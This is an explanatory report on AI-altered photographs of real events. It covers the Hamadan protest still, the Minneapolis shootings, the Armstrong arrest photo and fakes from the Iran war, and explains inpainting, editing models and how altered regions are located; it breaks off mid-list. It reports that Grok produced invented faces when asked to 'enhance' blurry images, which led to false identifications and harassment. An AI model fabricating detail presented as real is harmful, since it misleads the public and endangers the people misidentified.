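# Synthetic embellishment of real events, and why partial fakes are hard to counter

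## What an embellished image of a real event is

Synthetic embellishment is the use of AI to add, remove or change something in a recording of a real event. The result is partly true, unlike more familiar fakes, which a model generates entirely. Some researchers argue that partial fakes are harder to detect, and people who document human rights abuses worry that such fakes weaken trust in genuine evidence.

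A picture from Iran is a fairly clear example. Protests began there on 28 December 2025, and on 31 December Farzad Seifikaran, a senior reporter at BBC Persian, shared a video from the city of Hamadan of protesters standing motionless in front of a water cannon. The Persian-language account of Israel's Foreign Ministry then posted a still image of the same scene, but with police spraying two of the protesters directly with a hose. The Jerusalem Post relayed the post, with its caption about a government that trembles before its people, without questioning the picture. The fact-checking site Misbar traced the image to the video in *Altered and Misleading Footage Circulating From Iranian Protests* (2026).

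The police did use water in the original, so the difference between the two is smaller than a quick retelling suggests. According to Misbar, they sprinkle it from a hose outside the frame to disperse the crowd, then two people step forward and an officer addresses them through a loudspeaker. The altered still adds a jet aimed at those two people. It also has hands that merge into bodies, a missing foot, irregular faces in the background, and gibberish on the police vests that differs from one vest to the next. Al Bawaba's *Israel uses AI propaganda to fuel protests in Iran* (2026) recorded that some early critics took the insignia for Hebrew. It remains unclear who altered the still or what tool they used. Misbar blames the ministry account in its heading, but its evidence concerns the picture and where it came from, and could not show whether the account's staff altered the still or found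 it already altered.

### Three conditions

A file counts as an embellishment here if it depicts a core event that did happen, uses a genuine recording of that event as its base, and has an added element. An added element is anything the recording does not support, including anything an editor took out or changed. In the Hamadan still, the core event is the protest, the base is Seifikaran's video, and the added element is the direct jet of water.

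An embellishment is material if it would lead a viewer to a different conclusion about the core event, so the same embellishment can be material to one conclusion and not to another. A viewer who concludes from the Hamadan still that Iranian police used water against protesters is right, but one who concludes that police aimed a hose at two people standing a few steps away believes something the video does not show.

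The closest technical definition comes from *FakeParts* (Brison, Daiboo and colleagues, 2025), which describes a class of video fakes made by manipulating particular regions or stretches of time in otherwise authentic footage. This class is broader than the definition used here because the footage doesn't have to record an important event. It includes face swaps on celebrity clips and changes of visual style. However, it excludes still images, which the definition used here covers.

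Each condition rules out something that resembles embellishment. A file that isn't based on a recording is a whole fabrication, even if the event was real. During the same Iranian protests, a video circulated of a vast crowd holding up lit phones at night. People were marching in Iran, but the march in the video was never filmed. Its creator said she had made it with AI tools because the protests inspired her, according to DW's *AI fakes and old videos mislead on Iran protests* (2026).

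A real picture with a false caption doesn't meet the third condition, because nobody has altered the file. DW also found an example of this, a clip of a man pulling down a flag that users presented as the capture of a Revolutionary Guard building in Iran. The clip came from Nepal in September 2025. Fact-checkers can expose such a case by finding the original and checking its date, but inspecting the pixels wouldn't help.

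A photograph is staged when the photographer arranges the scene before taking it, for example by moving a child's toy onto rubble. The file is unaltered, but the scene it records was arranged. Critics accused photographers of staging pictures during the 2006 war in Lebanon. *Reuters reveal fallout of Hajj controversy* (2007), published by the British photographers' group EPUK, treats staging as a separate charge from digital alteration, one that new rules about software would do little to address.

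Ordinary retouching comes closest to embellishment, and news agencies have long separated the two with rules about what a photographer may do. The Reuters handbook, as reproduced by CBS News, let photographers crop, resize and balance tone and colour. It forbade additions, deletions and any tonal change that disguises part of the image or alters its context, with no exemption for small deletions. 1854 Photography's *Reuters maintains dogged silence on allegations of ‘staged images’* recounts that the Associated Press dismissed the photographer Narciso Contreras for using Photoshop to remove a single object from a picture. Under the definition here, that removal is also an embellishment, though whether it was material remains open.

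### Cases near the boundary

Cropping a picture does not make it an embellished image, because the camera still recorded everything left in the frame. A crop can mislead badly by leaving things out, but so can the choice of where to point the camera. The Hamadan video keeps the hose out of view, and nobody would call it altered for that. Erasing a person from the middle of a picture does count as embellishment, because the editor has to fill the gap, and the picture then shows an empty spot where the person was.

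Colour correction usually falls outside the definition too, because brightening a whole frame uniformly adds nothing to the scene. The exception is an adjustment strong enough to make something vanish or appear, such as deepening the shadows until a bystander disappears. The Reuters rule sets about the same limit. AI retouching is harder to classify. The photographs of eight Iranian women that Donald Trump posted in April 2026 had new black backgrounds and smoothed skin, but the underlying portraits were real. In *The Real Iranian Women Protesters Trump Made Look Synthetic*, Alimardani (2026) insists on calling this enhancement, because the picture keeps a link to a life that someone can verify. Under the three conditions, the backgrounds count as an added element, but they don't misrepresent whether the women were arrested.

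Composites are harder to classify. Suppose an editor joins two real photographs of the same riot, taken ten minutes apart, so that a running man and a burning shop share a frame. The result is an embellishment because viewers would draw conclusions from the combination, which neither photograph supports, even though every part is genuine. A real example from October 2026 is less clear. An image spread of a woman holding a "Refugees welcome here" sign in front of a looted shop, supposedly during protests in Paris. Lead Stories' *Image Of Woman With 'Refugees Welcome Here' Sign* (2026) identified it as an AI-altered version of a photograph taken in London in 2016. The original photograph therefore shows a different event from the one the image supposedly shows. Unless the shop comes from a genuine picture of the Paris unrest, the image contains no recording of that event and belongs with the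 fabrications, or with miscaptioned pictures that have added scenery.

The last boundary case is a picture that someone builds from a witness's account. *Generative AI and Atrocity Denial in War* (Alimardani and Rigot, 2026) describes a woman in Tehran who watched crews wash protesters' blood from the streets of her neighbourhood in January 2026 and took no photographs because security forces were close by. A generated image of people cleaning blood off an Iranian street later circulated as real, and Full Fact's *Fake image of people cleaning blood off street in Iran shared online* pointed to its faulty perspective and nonsensical shop signs. Even if the testimony is entirely true, the image is a whole fabrication in the sense used here, because it is not based on a recording. An honest, clearly labelled reconstruction would be one too, since the term describes how someone made the file and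 implies nothing about motive. Fact-checkers' categories do not always match this definition. Full Fact rated the image "altered" for Facebook's purposes, a word that would better fit the still from Hamadan.

### What makes a grievance real

Many embellished files concern events that people are angry about. In this report, a file is "tied to a real grievance" if someone has documented the wrong people complain of without relying on the image. Using the term does not imply a view on the wider conflict or excuse the alteration.

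The Hamadan still easily passes that test, because the evidence for the protests and the crackdown doesn't depend on it. Human Rights Watch (2026) and Amnesty International jointly found, from interviews with 26 people, official statements and dozens of verified videos, that Iranian security forces had unlawfully used rifles, shotguns, water cannon, tear gas and beatings against largely peaceful protesters. They counted at least 28 protesters and bystanders killed between 31 December and 3 January, one of them in Hamadan province. The UK government's *Country bulletin Iran* (2026) separately cites BBC reporting of 30 December, by which time BBC Persian had verified footage of demonstrations in Hamadan city.

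An image of the French unrest of October 2026 shows an elderly couple standing in their underwear near masked rioters who have apparently robbed them. The riots were real, but Lead Stories' *FAKE Image Of Elderly French Couple Robbed Of Clothing* (2026) found that the picture was AI-made and the robbery unconfirmed. In this case, the only support for the complaint is the robbery claim that the image illustrates.

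### Beirut, August 2006

Embellishment is older than generative AI. On 5 August 2006 Reuters published a photograph by Adnan Hajj, a Lebanese freelancer, of smoke over Beirut after an Israeli air strike. The original caption, which Columbia Journalism Review reprinted, described burning buildings in the suburbs and said the attack had flattened many of them. The strike was real, but the picture showed more smoke than the camera had recorded. Someone had used Photoshop's clone tool, which copies pixels from one part of a picture to another, to add a second plume beside the first.

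Bloggers noticed the alteration within a day. Reuters withdrew the picture on the Sunday and replaced it with the unaltered photograph, according to the NZ Herald. It then found that a second Hajj picture had been altered in the same way. Reuters (2007) reported after its inquiry that cloning had increased the number of flares falling from an Israeli F-16 from one to three. Newspapers had repeated a description of the flares as missiles; The Irish Times' *Journalist fired for altering photos* describes the plane as "supposedly firing missiles". Reuters ended its relationship with Hajj, removed all of his roughly 920 pictures from sale and dismissed its chief photographer for the Middle East.

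Hajj denied deliberately manipulating the smoke picture, saying he had been removing dust marks in poor light, and denied altering the F-16 picture at all. Reuters chief executive Tom Glocer said in a speech that the inquiry had found the manipulation deliberate, with an "aesthetic, not political" motive. EPUK found this slightly awkward because the revised Reuters rules seemed to suggest that there was some truth in Hajj's dust explanation. They banned cloning except to remove sensor dust, and told photographers to leave that job to desks with calibrated screens.

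People disagreed about how much the extra smoke mattered. Columbia Journalism Review wrote that it made the devastation look twice as bad. A former Reuters photographer told EPUK that it was perplexing to add slightly more smoke to a picture that already showed severe destruction. Neither doubted that the air strike had happened. Whether the change mattered depends on whether a viewer wanted to know if Israel had bombed Beirut or how heavily it had done so.

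### How the tools invent detail

The clone tool could only copy smoke already in the photograph, and the repetition helped reveal that Hajj's picture had been altered. Current tools generate new detail, and most use diffusion models, which have dominated image editing since 2022 according to the survey *Instruction-based Image Editing* (2026). During training, a program adds random noise to a very large number of pictures, and the model learns to remove it. To make an image, the model starts with noise and removes a little at each step, guided by a text prompt, until a picture remains. It usually works on a compressed version of the image, which another network expands into pixels at the end. This process produces a picture that is probable given the training data and the prompt, but it never compares that picture with the scene that was in front of the camera.

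Inpainting regenerates one region of a picture. The user paints a mask over the region and describes what should appear there. The model then clears noise as usual, but at each step the program puts the original picture back everywhere outside the mask, with as much noise on it as the new part still has. If the mask is 1 inside the region and 0 outside, each step computes:

*picture = mask × generated + (1 − mask) × original*

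The model therefore generates the new content to fit the light and perspective of the real surroundings. *NEP* (2025) describes this blending as the method that needs no extra training, and also describes a second family of methods in which developers train the model with the mask as an additional input channel. In both cases, the model works without the original content under the mask, so if a user asks it to remove a person, it has to make up the wall behind them.

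Instruction-based editing dispenses with the mask. The user types a sentence, for example a request to have the officer spray the two people in front, and the system works out where and what to change. A typical system proceeds in this order:

1. An encoder converts the source picture into tokens, lists of numbers that each stand for a small patch.
2. A language component interprets the sentence. In *VIBE* (2026) a vision-language model, one that takes in pictures as well as text, processes the instruction together with the source image, so that its guidance fits that particular picture.
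3. The diffusion model starts from noise and generates a new set of image tokens. *Image Editing As Programs with Diffusion Models* (2025) explains how the text, the source picture and the new picture sit in one sequence, which lets every new patch draw on any part of the source.
4. A decoder turns the new tokens into pixels.

An AI editor that embellishes a photo of a real event produces a new picture of the whole scene. *SpotEdit* (2025) notes that two mainstream editors, FLUX-Kontext and Qwen-Image-Edit, regenerate the entire image without first separating what should stay from what should change. Even the parts that look untouched are redrawn, and they can differ from the original. *Rethinking Where to Edit* (He, 2026) reports that existing methods often change regions unrelated to the request.

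Doing an edit well can conflict with leaving the rest of the picture alone. In *DuET*, Troeshestova, Ustyuzhanin and Kastryulin (2026) observe that holding the model to the source picture at every step can leave an edit half done or unnatural. Their method relaxes this constraint in the middle steps and then restores it, which improves the edit but makes the result somewhat less faithful to the source. The Hamadan still has damage across background faces and the lettering on vests, as one would expect from a tool that redraws the full frame, but this is an inference from the flaws, and other tools could have caused them. In *LocateEdit-Bench*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) describe instruction-based editing as the standard method in current tools. It tends to redraw the whole picture, which makes the altered part harder to find.

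Upscaling, or AI enhancement, can embellish a picture without anyone intending it. Developers take sharp photographs, shrink or blur copies of them, and train a model to reconstruct something like the originals from the copies. A user then gives the model a small or blurred picture and gets back a large, crisp one. But the small picture does not contain enough information to determine what the large one should look like. At four times the width and height, each pixel becomes sixteen, so a face measuring 20 by 20 pixels grows from 400 pixels to 6,400. Many different faces would shrink to the same 400 pixels, and the model produces a plausible one.

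Researchers call the errors hallucinations, though some define the term differently than a news editor would. *Hallucination Score* (2025) counts added detail as a hallucination if it changes the meaning of the scene or produces wrong facial features or distorted text, but accepts new texture that would not look out of place to an observer. A picture can therefore score well if its details look natural, whether or not they match the real scene. That standard suits holiday photographs but is nearly the opposite of what evidence requires, since a convincing wrong face could do more harm than a mangled one.

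*VHA* (2026) sets a stricter test. A vision-language model writes questions and answers about the upscaled picture and about the true high-resolution one, then checks each set against both pictures. This reveals what the upscaler lost or changed as well as what it added. The method needs the true high-resolution picture, so it can't be used on a blurred frame from a protest video that someone upscaled because no sharper version exists.

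### The argument to be tested

Parts of the case that partial fakes are harder to counter than whole ones appear in separate places. Brison and colleagues make the claim about detection, for instance, and Alimardani and Rigot describe how a discredited image can serve those who deny a real atrocity. Put together, the argument has four premises:

1. Software and people find it harder to spot a change to part of a genuine recording than to spot a wholly generated file.
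2. Provenance records, which store a file's history, and labels tell a viewer that someone altered the file, and do not tell the viewer whether the alteration matters.
3. The true surroundings of an added element lend it belief that it would not earn alone.
4. Rejecting the picture because of its added element also casts doubt on the core event.

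## What the added element does: cases from 2025 and 2026

All four premises concern the added element, but its effect varies widely. Some additions that fact-checkers documented in 2025 and 2026 looked like evidence of a crime, while others did little more than make a blurred scene look sharp. An invented gun needs a different correction from a slightly sharper face, so it helps to sort the cases by what the false part does before testing the premises.

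### Invented evidence

On 24 January 2026, federal immigration agents in Minneapolis shot and killed Alex Pretti, a 37-year-old intensive care nurse. The Department of Homeland Security said he had approached them with a handgun. Several people filmed the scene. In *AI-enhanced image depicting shooting of Minnesota nurse includes hallucinations*, a fact check for the news agency AFP, Roley reports that The New York Times and the investigative group Bellingcat verified footage in which Pretti never draws the pistol he was licensed to carry. An agent had apparently taken it from him by the time the shooting began.

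By the next day a much sharper picture was circulating, in which agents surround a kneeling man and one points a gun at his head. In *Fact Check*, an article for Lead Stories, Thompson traced it to a real frame about a minute into a video that a woman in a pink coat is believed to have filmed. Thompson enlarged the frame from a copy that seemed not to have been sharpened and laid it over the viral picture. The general shapes matched, but in the viral picture a kneeling agent had lost his head and both hands, and a boot had turned into a chunk of ice. Another agent's hand, where the head should have been, now had a clearly visible wedding band.

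The most important detail was the object in Pretti's right hand. Some people who saw the sharpened image took it for a gun, but footage from other angles shows that it was a phone. Raymond A. Thomas III, a retired US general, posted the picture without a caption in response to officials' statements about the shooting, according to the PolitiFact fact check *Social media users spread AI-manipulated image of Alex Pretti holding gun* (Briceño, 2026). Briceño also ran the picture through Google's Gemini, which detected SynthID, the hidden watermark that Google's image tools leave in their output.

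Briceño writes that the object in the altered picture resembles a handgun, while Roley notes that it is still blurred. The software may therefore have added very little at that spot, and saying that it turned a phone into a gun may overstate the change. It did sharpen the rest of the picture, which could have persuaded viewers that the image was detailed enough to show what the object was. Many of them had already heard the official account of an armed man. This explanation is an inference, but it fits the range of reactions. Roley found that some users posted the picture to condemn the agents' use of force and others to prove that Pretti was pulling out a weapon.

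Other Minneapolis stills did contain an invented weapon. After the Department of Homeland Security released a photograph of Pretti's pistol, users tried to match it to the blurry video with AI tools. The tools produced sharp, detailed images of a weapon that did not match the original. CP24's *Here’s how AI enhanced photos created fake news surrounding the Minnesota shootings* describes these attempts and includes an interview with Giancarlo Fiorella, Bellingcat's director of research.

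The same article describes an earlier shooting, in which a masked agent of Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) killed Renee Good, another Minneapolis resident, on 7 January. Users asked Grok, the chatbot built into X, to show the agent without his mask. Fiorella pointed out that the tool could not reconstruct the man's real face, so the one it produced was invented. According to NPR reporting cited by CP24, the image helped people wrongly identify the agent as Steve Grove, publisher of the Minnesota Star Tribune, and users began to search for him and target him. Court documents later identified the agent as another man, who had no connection to the newspaper.

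Something similar had happened four months earlier in Utah. On 11 September 2025, the day after a gunman killed the conservative activist Charlie Kirk at Utah Valley University, the FBI released blurry security-camera pictures of a "person of interest" and asked the public for help. Several X users asked Grok to enhance them. PolitiFact's *Image altered by AI led to false claims about shooter* found that Grok had produced a picture of a different person, and that in response to one request for better quality, it generated a lookalike of the Venezuelan president Nicolás Maduro.

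The Washington County Sheriff's Office in Utah posted an AI-generated picture of the Charlie Kirk shooting suspect on Facebook as a "much clearer image of the suspect", with Grok's watermark still on it. FOX 13 News' *Stop sharing fake, AI-generated photos of Charlie Kirk shooting suspect* compared it with the FBI's photographs and found a wristwatch that appears in none of them. DW's *Fact check* (2025) also found a meaningless symbol on the cap and an added bystander in black trousers behind the man. Another fake showed black shoelaces where the FBI's picture seems to show white ones. Some fakes carried FOX 13's watermark, presumably because someone had given the software the station's copy of an FBI image.

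On 12 September the authorities published a mugshot of the man they had arrested. People compared it with the AI version, which someone had made to help find the suspect. They saw that the nose, mouth and chin did not match and concluded that the police had the wrong man. DW points out that the features differed because software had generated the face in the AI version.

### Changed emotion

On 22 January 2026, two days before Pretti's death, federal agents in Minnesota arrested Nekima Levy Armstrong, a civil rights lawyer. She had taken part in a protest that disrupted a service at a St Paul church where an ICE official is a pastor. Kristi Noem, the Homeland Security Secretary, posted a photograph of the arrest in which Armstrong has a neutral expression. About 30 minutes later the White House account posted what looked like the same photograph, except that Armstrong was sobbing, with tears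 running down her face. Vice President JD Vance reposted it, according to CBS News' *White House posts an altered photo of Minnesota protester's arrest*.

The altered picture had no label and no obvious flaws. NOTUS's *White House Admits to Sharing a Fake Photo of Minnesota Activist* observed that the change was apparent only next to the earlier post. Without Noem's version, a critic would have had to rely on other evidence, such as the video Armstrong's husband took of the arrest. *Minnesota activist released after she catches White House manipulating images* (Brook and Raza, 2026) reports that the video runs for more than seven minutes, during which agents handcuff her and lead her to a vehicle, and that she never appears to cry. It also shows an agent filming her on a phone. He assured her that the footage would not go on Twitter and said, "We don't want to create a false narrative."

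The technical evidence was less consistent. The Intercept's *White House Doctored Photo With AI* (2026) reported that a first SynthID test indicated someone had altered the picture with Google's tools. A later test gave the opposite result, and Google did not explain the discrepancy. Hany Farid, a digital forensics expert at the University of California, Berkeley, told CBS News that someone had probably used AI but that it was unclear how.

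There is less doubt about who published the picture first, because image search tools found no copy older than the White House post. When asked about it, the White House referred reporters to a message in which its spokesman Kaelan Dorr called the picture a meme and promised more. It's hard to see how a viewer could have recognised it as a meme, since the official caption described a real arrest and the whole picture looked like an ordinary news photograph.

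### False clarity

Sometimes an added element only makes the camera seem to have recorded more than it did, without accusing anyone. In March 2026, during the war that followed American and Israeli strikes on Iran, people shared and media outlets published a photograph of a US pilot kneeling in front of a Kuwaiti man after parachuting from his jet. *AI-enhanced images of real events distort view of Mideast war* (Gkogkou and Fitzpatrick, 2026) reports that AFP's fact-checkers found a SynthID watermark in the picture and noticed that the pilot seemed to have four fingers on each hand.

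The scene itself appears to be genuine, although a hurried fact-checker who stopped there could have called it a fake. A video of the same encounter had circulated since 2 March, satellite imagery confirmed the location, and reports that day described Kuwait shooting down three US warplanes by mistake. AFP then found an earlier, blurry copy of the photograph on Telegram that matched the sharp one but had none of the detail in the pilot's face. Verification tools classified the blurry copy as real. AFP inferred that someone had made the sharp one from it, which is likely, although nobody has identified who did it.

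The same AFP article describes a case that closely resembles the Beirut smoke of 2006, with a picture that exaggerated a real strike. After Iranian strikes near Erbil airport in Iraq on 1 March, users shared a picture of an enormous blaze. The original shows the same scene with duller colours and a much smaller fire and column of smoke.

### A stranger's face in an old protest

The looted shop in the "Refugees welcome here" image is in Paris. The viral post showed two pictures side by side, one of a blonde woman in front of a shop with a broken window. Lead Stories traced that picture to a genuine video of the protests on 17 October 2026, in which she argues with a crowd outside what appears to be a Franprix supermarket and holds no sign. Facta's *No, la donna che si è opposta ai saccheggiatori in Francia* (2026), an Italian fact check, explains that she was trying to stop people looting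 the shop.

The other picture, which seems to show the same woman at a demonstration with the English sign, was the false one. A stock photograph from June 2016 shows the same signs and the same blue sweater outside the French embassy in London, but the sweater is worn by a different woman, who Facta notes is Black. The person who altered the picture replaced the protester and left the setting unchanged. The post mocked the woman for supposedly welcoming migrants and then having to defend a shop from them, although neither picture indicates who the looters were.

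The post embellishes only one of the two events it shows. The London half meets all three conditions, since it has a real demonstration, a genuine photograph of it and a woman who was not there. The Paris half is an unaltered video still. The post therefore embellishes a 2016 protest in London to discredit someone who appeared at a protest in Paris ten years later, and it is the unaltered Paris event that makes the lie persuasive.

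A satellite picture from the Iran war, however, fails the second condition, because its base picture does not record the event. The Tehran Times, a state-linked newspaper, posted "before and after" images of an American radar that an Iranian drone had supposedly destroyed in Qatar. DW's *Fact check* (2026) found that the site was a US naval base in Bahrain, that the "before" image matched a Google Earth capture from February 2025, and that AI had produced the damage in the "after" image. Iran had attacked the base, and genuine satellite images show damage there, but the attack came a year after the capture. The picture is therefore a fabrication that uses a real place as its setting. The same is true of some AI images of a protester in a Pink Panther costume, supposedly in France in October 2026. Full Fact's *Viral imagery of Pink Panther protester in France is AI-generated* (2026) found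 old photographs from other protests in them.

### Changed appearance

Two days after Pretti's death, the cable channel MS NOW, formerly MSNBC, showed an AI-altered portrait of him in his nurse's scrubs during its programme *Deadline: White House*. The original was an official portrait from the Department of Veterans Affairs, where he worked. The available copy was poor because it was a photograph of a photograph, and someone had run that copy through a generative model. According to PetaPixel's *This AI-Enhanced Photo of Alex Pretti Was Aired by Major News Outlets* (2026), the altered version gave him broader shoulders, a deeper tan and a less pronounced nose, and garbled the embroidery on his shirt.

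Viewers noticed the difference by comparing the two portraits. The podcaster Joe Rogan assumed that the channel had altered the picture itself to win Pretti more sympathy. A person with knowledge of the matter told TheWrap that staff had taken the picture from the internet (*Joe Rogan Mocks AI-Altered Alex Pretti Image Accidentally Aired by MS NOW*), and the Daily Mail and International Business Times had also run it. MS NOW replaced the picture on YouTube and added an editor's note that called the earlier one "AI-enhanced". PetaPixel suggests that the portrait was more flattering because image models tend to make people better-looking even when no one asks them to.

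### A robbery with no photograph underneath

By comparison, the picture of an elderly couple standing in their underwear among masked rioters was entirely fabricated, though it depicted the same unrest that produced the sign. The story behind it seems to come from a BFMTV broadcast on 17 October 2026. Dominique Rizet, the channel's police consultant, said he had just read in a police message that attackers had robbed an 80-year-old couple and left them almost naked in the Place de la République. Lead Stories transcribed the clip and noted that Rizet did not claim to have witnessed anything. According to Summers's *Photo of couple stripped bare in Paris riots is an AI-generated fake*, written for the Australian agency AAP, France 24 later reported that the Paris prosecutor's office knew of no such attack.

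An Israeli account posted the image on the day of the broadcast. The director of Infos-Israel.News told the BBC that her team had made it with ChatGPT, without a reference image. It was first shared with an AI label, but others reshared it without the label, and one popular post described it as a photograph of the couple with police officers who had come to help.

The picture of the couple was fairly simple to check. SynthID and OpenAI's own verification tool both identified it as made with OpenAI's software, which was enough to rule it out as a photograph. There was no original to find and no need to work out which parts were true. The Kuwait picture of the pilot also tested positive for a watermark, but that result alone would have led to the wrong verdict. AFP's staff had to do much more work to establish what was true in it.

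### How SalamPix pictures reached newsrooms

Most of the cases above spread through social media, but pictures can also reach newsrooms through photo agencies. SalamPix, an Iranian agency, supplied pictures to Abaca Press, an established French agency. Abaca passed them to ANP in the Netherlands and to the German picture services dpa Picture Alliance, ddp and Imago, where newsrooms got them. DW, Der Spiegel and the Dutch broadcaster RTL Nieuws all published SalamPix images. Baig and Kietzmann (2026) reconstruct this route for DW in *Fact check*.

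The checks failed because each buyer relied on the one before, and the fault lay with a supplier that everyone had already approved. According to Kaptur, a site about visual technology, ANP handles about 60,000 images a day from 129 partner agencies, far too many to inspect individually, so agencies vet a supplier once and then trust what it sends. German case law supports this practice through a principle known as agency privilege, which generally allows a publisher to rely on material from a recognised agency unless the publisher has concrete reasons for doubt.

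The Belgian agency Belga eventually tipped off ANP, which ran forensic and metadata checks and removed roughly 1,000 pictures in March 2026. Der Spiegel hired a forensics company, Neuramancer, to examine five suspicious images. The Decoder's *Iranian propaganda images made with AI* reports that Neuramancer judged three likely to be AI-generated and found traces of the image tool Flux 2 in a fourth, which showed an explosion in Tehran. The company cleared the fifth, which showed Iranian schoolgirls. An Iranian photographer admitted to supplying unlabelled pictures from a platform run by the Revolutionary Guards.

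Most of the SalamPix pictures that investigators have published look like whole fabrications, though people often describe them as doctored. Of the five, the explosion is the most likely to be an embellishment, but traces of a tool do not show whether it was used on a genuine photograph. The affair is better evidence of how an altered picture could reach a newspaper than of how often one does. ANP's block on the entire supplier probably shut out genuine pictures too, since the cleared photograph suggests that not everything SalamPix sold was false. Abaca's service also carried authentic photographs of a strike on a Tehran square, which people tried to discredit with scientific-looking "heatmaps", according to Tech Policy Press.

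None of the fact checks above gives a count of partly altered pictures, and their verdicts would be hard to add up because the labels vary. Lead Stories labelled the Pretti still "Flawed Enhance", the woman with the sign "Altered Image" and the elderly couple "Made With AI". Briceño's article calls the Pretti still manipulated in one place and AI-generated in another. The nearest figure comes from Kaptur's summary of a 2026 survey by Lars Bauernschmitt of the Hochschule Hannover, which covered 534 people in the picture industry. The survey found that 23.6 per cent of media outlets had unintentionally published AI-generated content, up from 18.6 per cent a year earlier, but that figure doesn't separate edited photographs from invented ones.

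The cases described here are also a skewed sample, because in each one someone had the original picture or independent footage of the same moment. An altered photograph whose original never surfaced would be much harder to expose, and it would be missing from this list. Fact-checkers' success in these cases is therefore weak evidence against the premise that partial fakes are harder to spot.

### When a change is material

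One way to test whether a change is material is to write down a viewer's conclusion about the core event, then ask whether someone who saw only the unaltered recording would have the same grounds for it. If so, the change is not material to that conclusion, however crude it looks. The table gives two conclusions for each picture.

| Altered picture | A conclusion the original also supports | A conclusion that depends on the alteration |
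|---|---|---|
| Sharpened still of the Pretti shooting | An agent held a gun close to a man on the ground | The man had a weapon in his hand |
| "Unmasked" agent in the Good shooting | A masked agent was at the scene | The agent had this particular face |
| "Enhanced" FBI picture in the Kirk case | A man in a cap and sunglasses was on the stairs | The man in the mugshot is someone else |
| Armstrong in tears | Federal agents arrested her | She broke down during the arrest |
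| US pilot in Kuwait | A pilot came down and met a local man | The pilot has these facial features |
| Fire near Erbil airport | Something was burning there | The fire was enormous |
| London protester with a new face | People demonstrated for refugees in 2016 | The woman from the Paris video was among them |

Of these cases, the Pretti still shows the largest difference in how much the alteration mattered from one use to another. Senator Dick Durbin, a Democrat from Illinois, displayed it on the Senate floor while condemning the killing of US citizens by federal officers. The alteration hardly mattered for that purpose, since Full Fact's *AI-enhanced image of Minneapolis shooting shared online* (2026) confirms that genuine videos show Pretti falling to the ground next to an agent who is holding a handgun. But the alteration may have been the only evidence for people who used the same image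 to argue that Pretti was armed. Durbin was still criticised for using it. The Peninsula's *'Misrepresent reality': AI-altered shooting image surfaces in US Senate* (2026) reports that several X users demanded an apology, and that Durbin's office said staff had not realised the image was "slightly edited" and regretted the mistake.

The gun case also shows a weakness in the test. If the object is blurred in both versions, someone who expected a weapon might have seen one in the original too, and the sharpening would then have changed nothing. Checking this would require showing each version to a separate group of people and comparing what they report. It is fair to say that the still misled people, but without such an experiment it is less certain that the AI's contribution was the cause.

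Lawyers who spoke to The Intercept disagreed about how much Armstrong's tears mattered. Jeffrey Lichtman, a defence attorney, thought the picture made her look weak and scared, which some people might take as a sign of guilt. Ron Kuby, a civil rights lawyer, expected no meaningful sanction from a judge and considered the prosecution itself the real outrage. Kuby may be right about the court, but the test is what viewers believe about the event, and by that test the change is plainly material. The editor altered only her demeanour, leaving the arrest, the agent and the handcuffs as they were. Her lawyer, who was present, described her as calm and dignified, but the picture shows her in tears.

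The change to the Kuwait picture would be material only if someone tried to identify the pilot from his face, which is how the trouble in the Good and Kirk cases began. Most viewers would want to know only that an American pilot had landed among Kuwaitis, and the blurry version supports that.

The table excludes the MS NOW portrait because it isn't a recording of the shooting or any other disputed event. Seeing the handsomer Pretti wouldn't have changed anyone's conclusion about how he died, but it might have made them feel sorrier for him, which was Rogan's complaint. The test leaves out sympathy, which affects how people judge an event even when their account of the facts stays the same. But a definition that counted every such effect would also have to treat flattering light and a well-chosen photograph as material.

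The size of a change is a poor guide to whether it is material. James O'Brien, a computer scientist at Berkeley, told Gkogkou and Fitzpatrick that even small changes "can end up telling a very different story". The White House picture looked the same as Noem's apart from one woman's face, while software probably redrew most of the frame when someone sharpened the Kuwait picture. Detection software that scored the two by altered area would rank the Kuwait picture as worse, although it was less harmful.

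### People who were trying to help

The test applies whatever the editor intended, and many of these editors may not have meant to deceive anyone. Fiorella told CP24 that the upscaled Minneapolis pictures came from "ordinary people, who were wanting to find out exactly what happened". The Kirk pictures began with an FBI appeal for help, and one Facebook user openly described a contribution as an AI "clean up". Jim Bueermann, a former police chief in California, accepted that such people think they are helping but told FOX 13 News that they are "doing exactly the opposite". He rejected the comparison with a police sketch and worried that witnesses might not call if the person they suspected didn't match the more popular fake.

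NewsGuard, which monitors disinformation, is less charitable, warning that enhanced footage can misrepresent reality "in service to advancing an agenda". Both accounts could be true of the same picture, since one person may sharpen it and another may find a use for it. They are hard to check because the makers of the Pretti still, the Pretti portrait and the Kuwait picture are unknown. Only the Armstrong picture can be traced to a publisher that had every reason to know what the original looked like.

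Most of those who spread these pictures widely had not made them and did not know what the software had done. Durbin's staff and MS NOW both said so. After the public pointed out its mistake, the sheriff's office in Utah added a disclaimer that the picture "appears to be an AI enhanced photo". It refused to take down the post, which users had already shared more than 1,000 times, saying that government agencies should not delete posts. Kay Burley, a former Sky News presenter, had shared the Pretti still as a "deeply troubling image". When someone told her it was AI-generated, she replied that there was a difference between a photo and an image.

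## How software locates an altered region

Software can help determine whether a suspicious picture of a real event was altered, and where. *GIFTBench* (Dou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) treats these as separate tasks. Detection gives one verdict for the whole image, while localization produces a mask that marks each pixel as altered or untouched. Whether an alteration is material depends on facts outside the file. A perfect mask of the White House picture of Nekima Levy Armstrong would cover the tears on her face, but a checker would need the video of the arrest to see that she did not appear to cry.

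### When the original is available

Finding the altered region is easiest when the checker has the unaltered recording. A program first aligns the two pictures, because copies posted online often differ in size or cropping. It finds distinctive points in both, such as the corners of a window, then shifts and scales one picture so that the points match. It then subtracts one picture from the other, pixel by pixel. Brightness usually runs from 0 to 255, so a pixel with a value of 140 in one picture and 143 in the other leaves a difference of only 3, which looks almost black. In the resulting image, untouched areas are almost black and altered areas are bright patches. A person can inspect the patches directly, or the program can mark every pixel whose difference exceeds a threshold. Thompson did a version of this by eye, overlaying the Pretti frame on the viral picture.

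The threshold is hard to choose because saving a file again changes many pixels slightly, even if nobody has edited the scene. Zhuang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *SIGMA*, tried several thresholds on pairs of original and edited images. A threshold of 0 filled the mask with noise, while 10 worked best on average. The results got steadily worse at 20, 30 and 40 as the program began to miss subtle edits.

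Subtraction shows that two files differ, but not which one was altered. In Armstrong's case, people could work that out from the order of the posts and her husband's video. An original is still far more useful than a mask, because it also shows what the added element replaced. A mask over Pretti's right hand could at most indicate that something there had changed, whereas other footage showed that he was holding a phone.

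### Working from a single file

Fact-checkers often have only the suspicious file. Researchers call the task of finding the altered region without an original blind localization, and most tools for it follow roughly the same steps:

1. The program reads the pixels and, in some tools, the compression data stored in the file.
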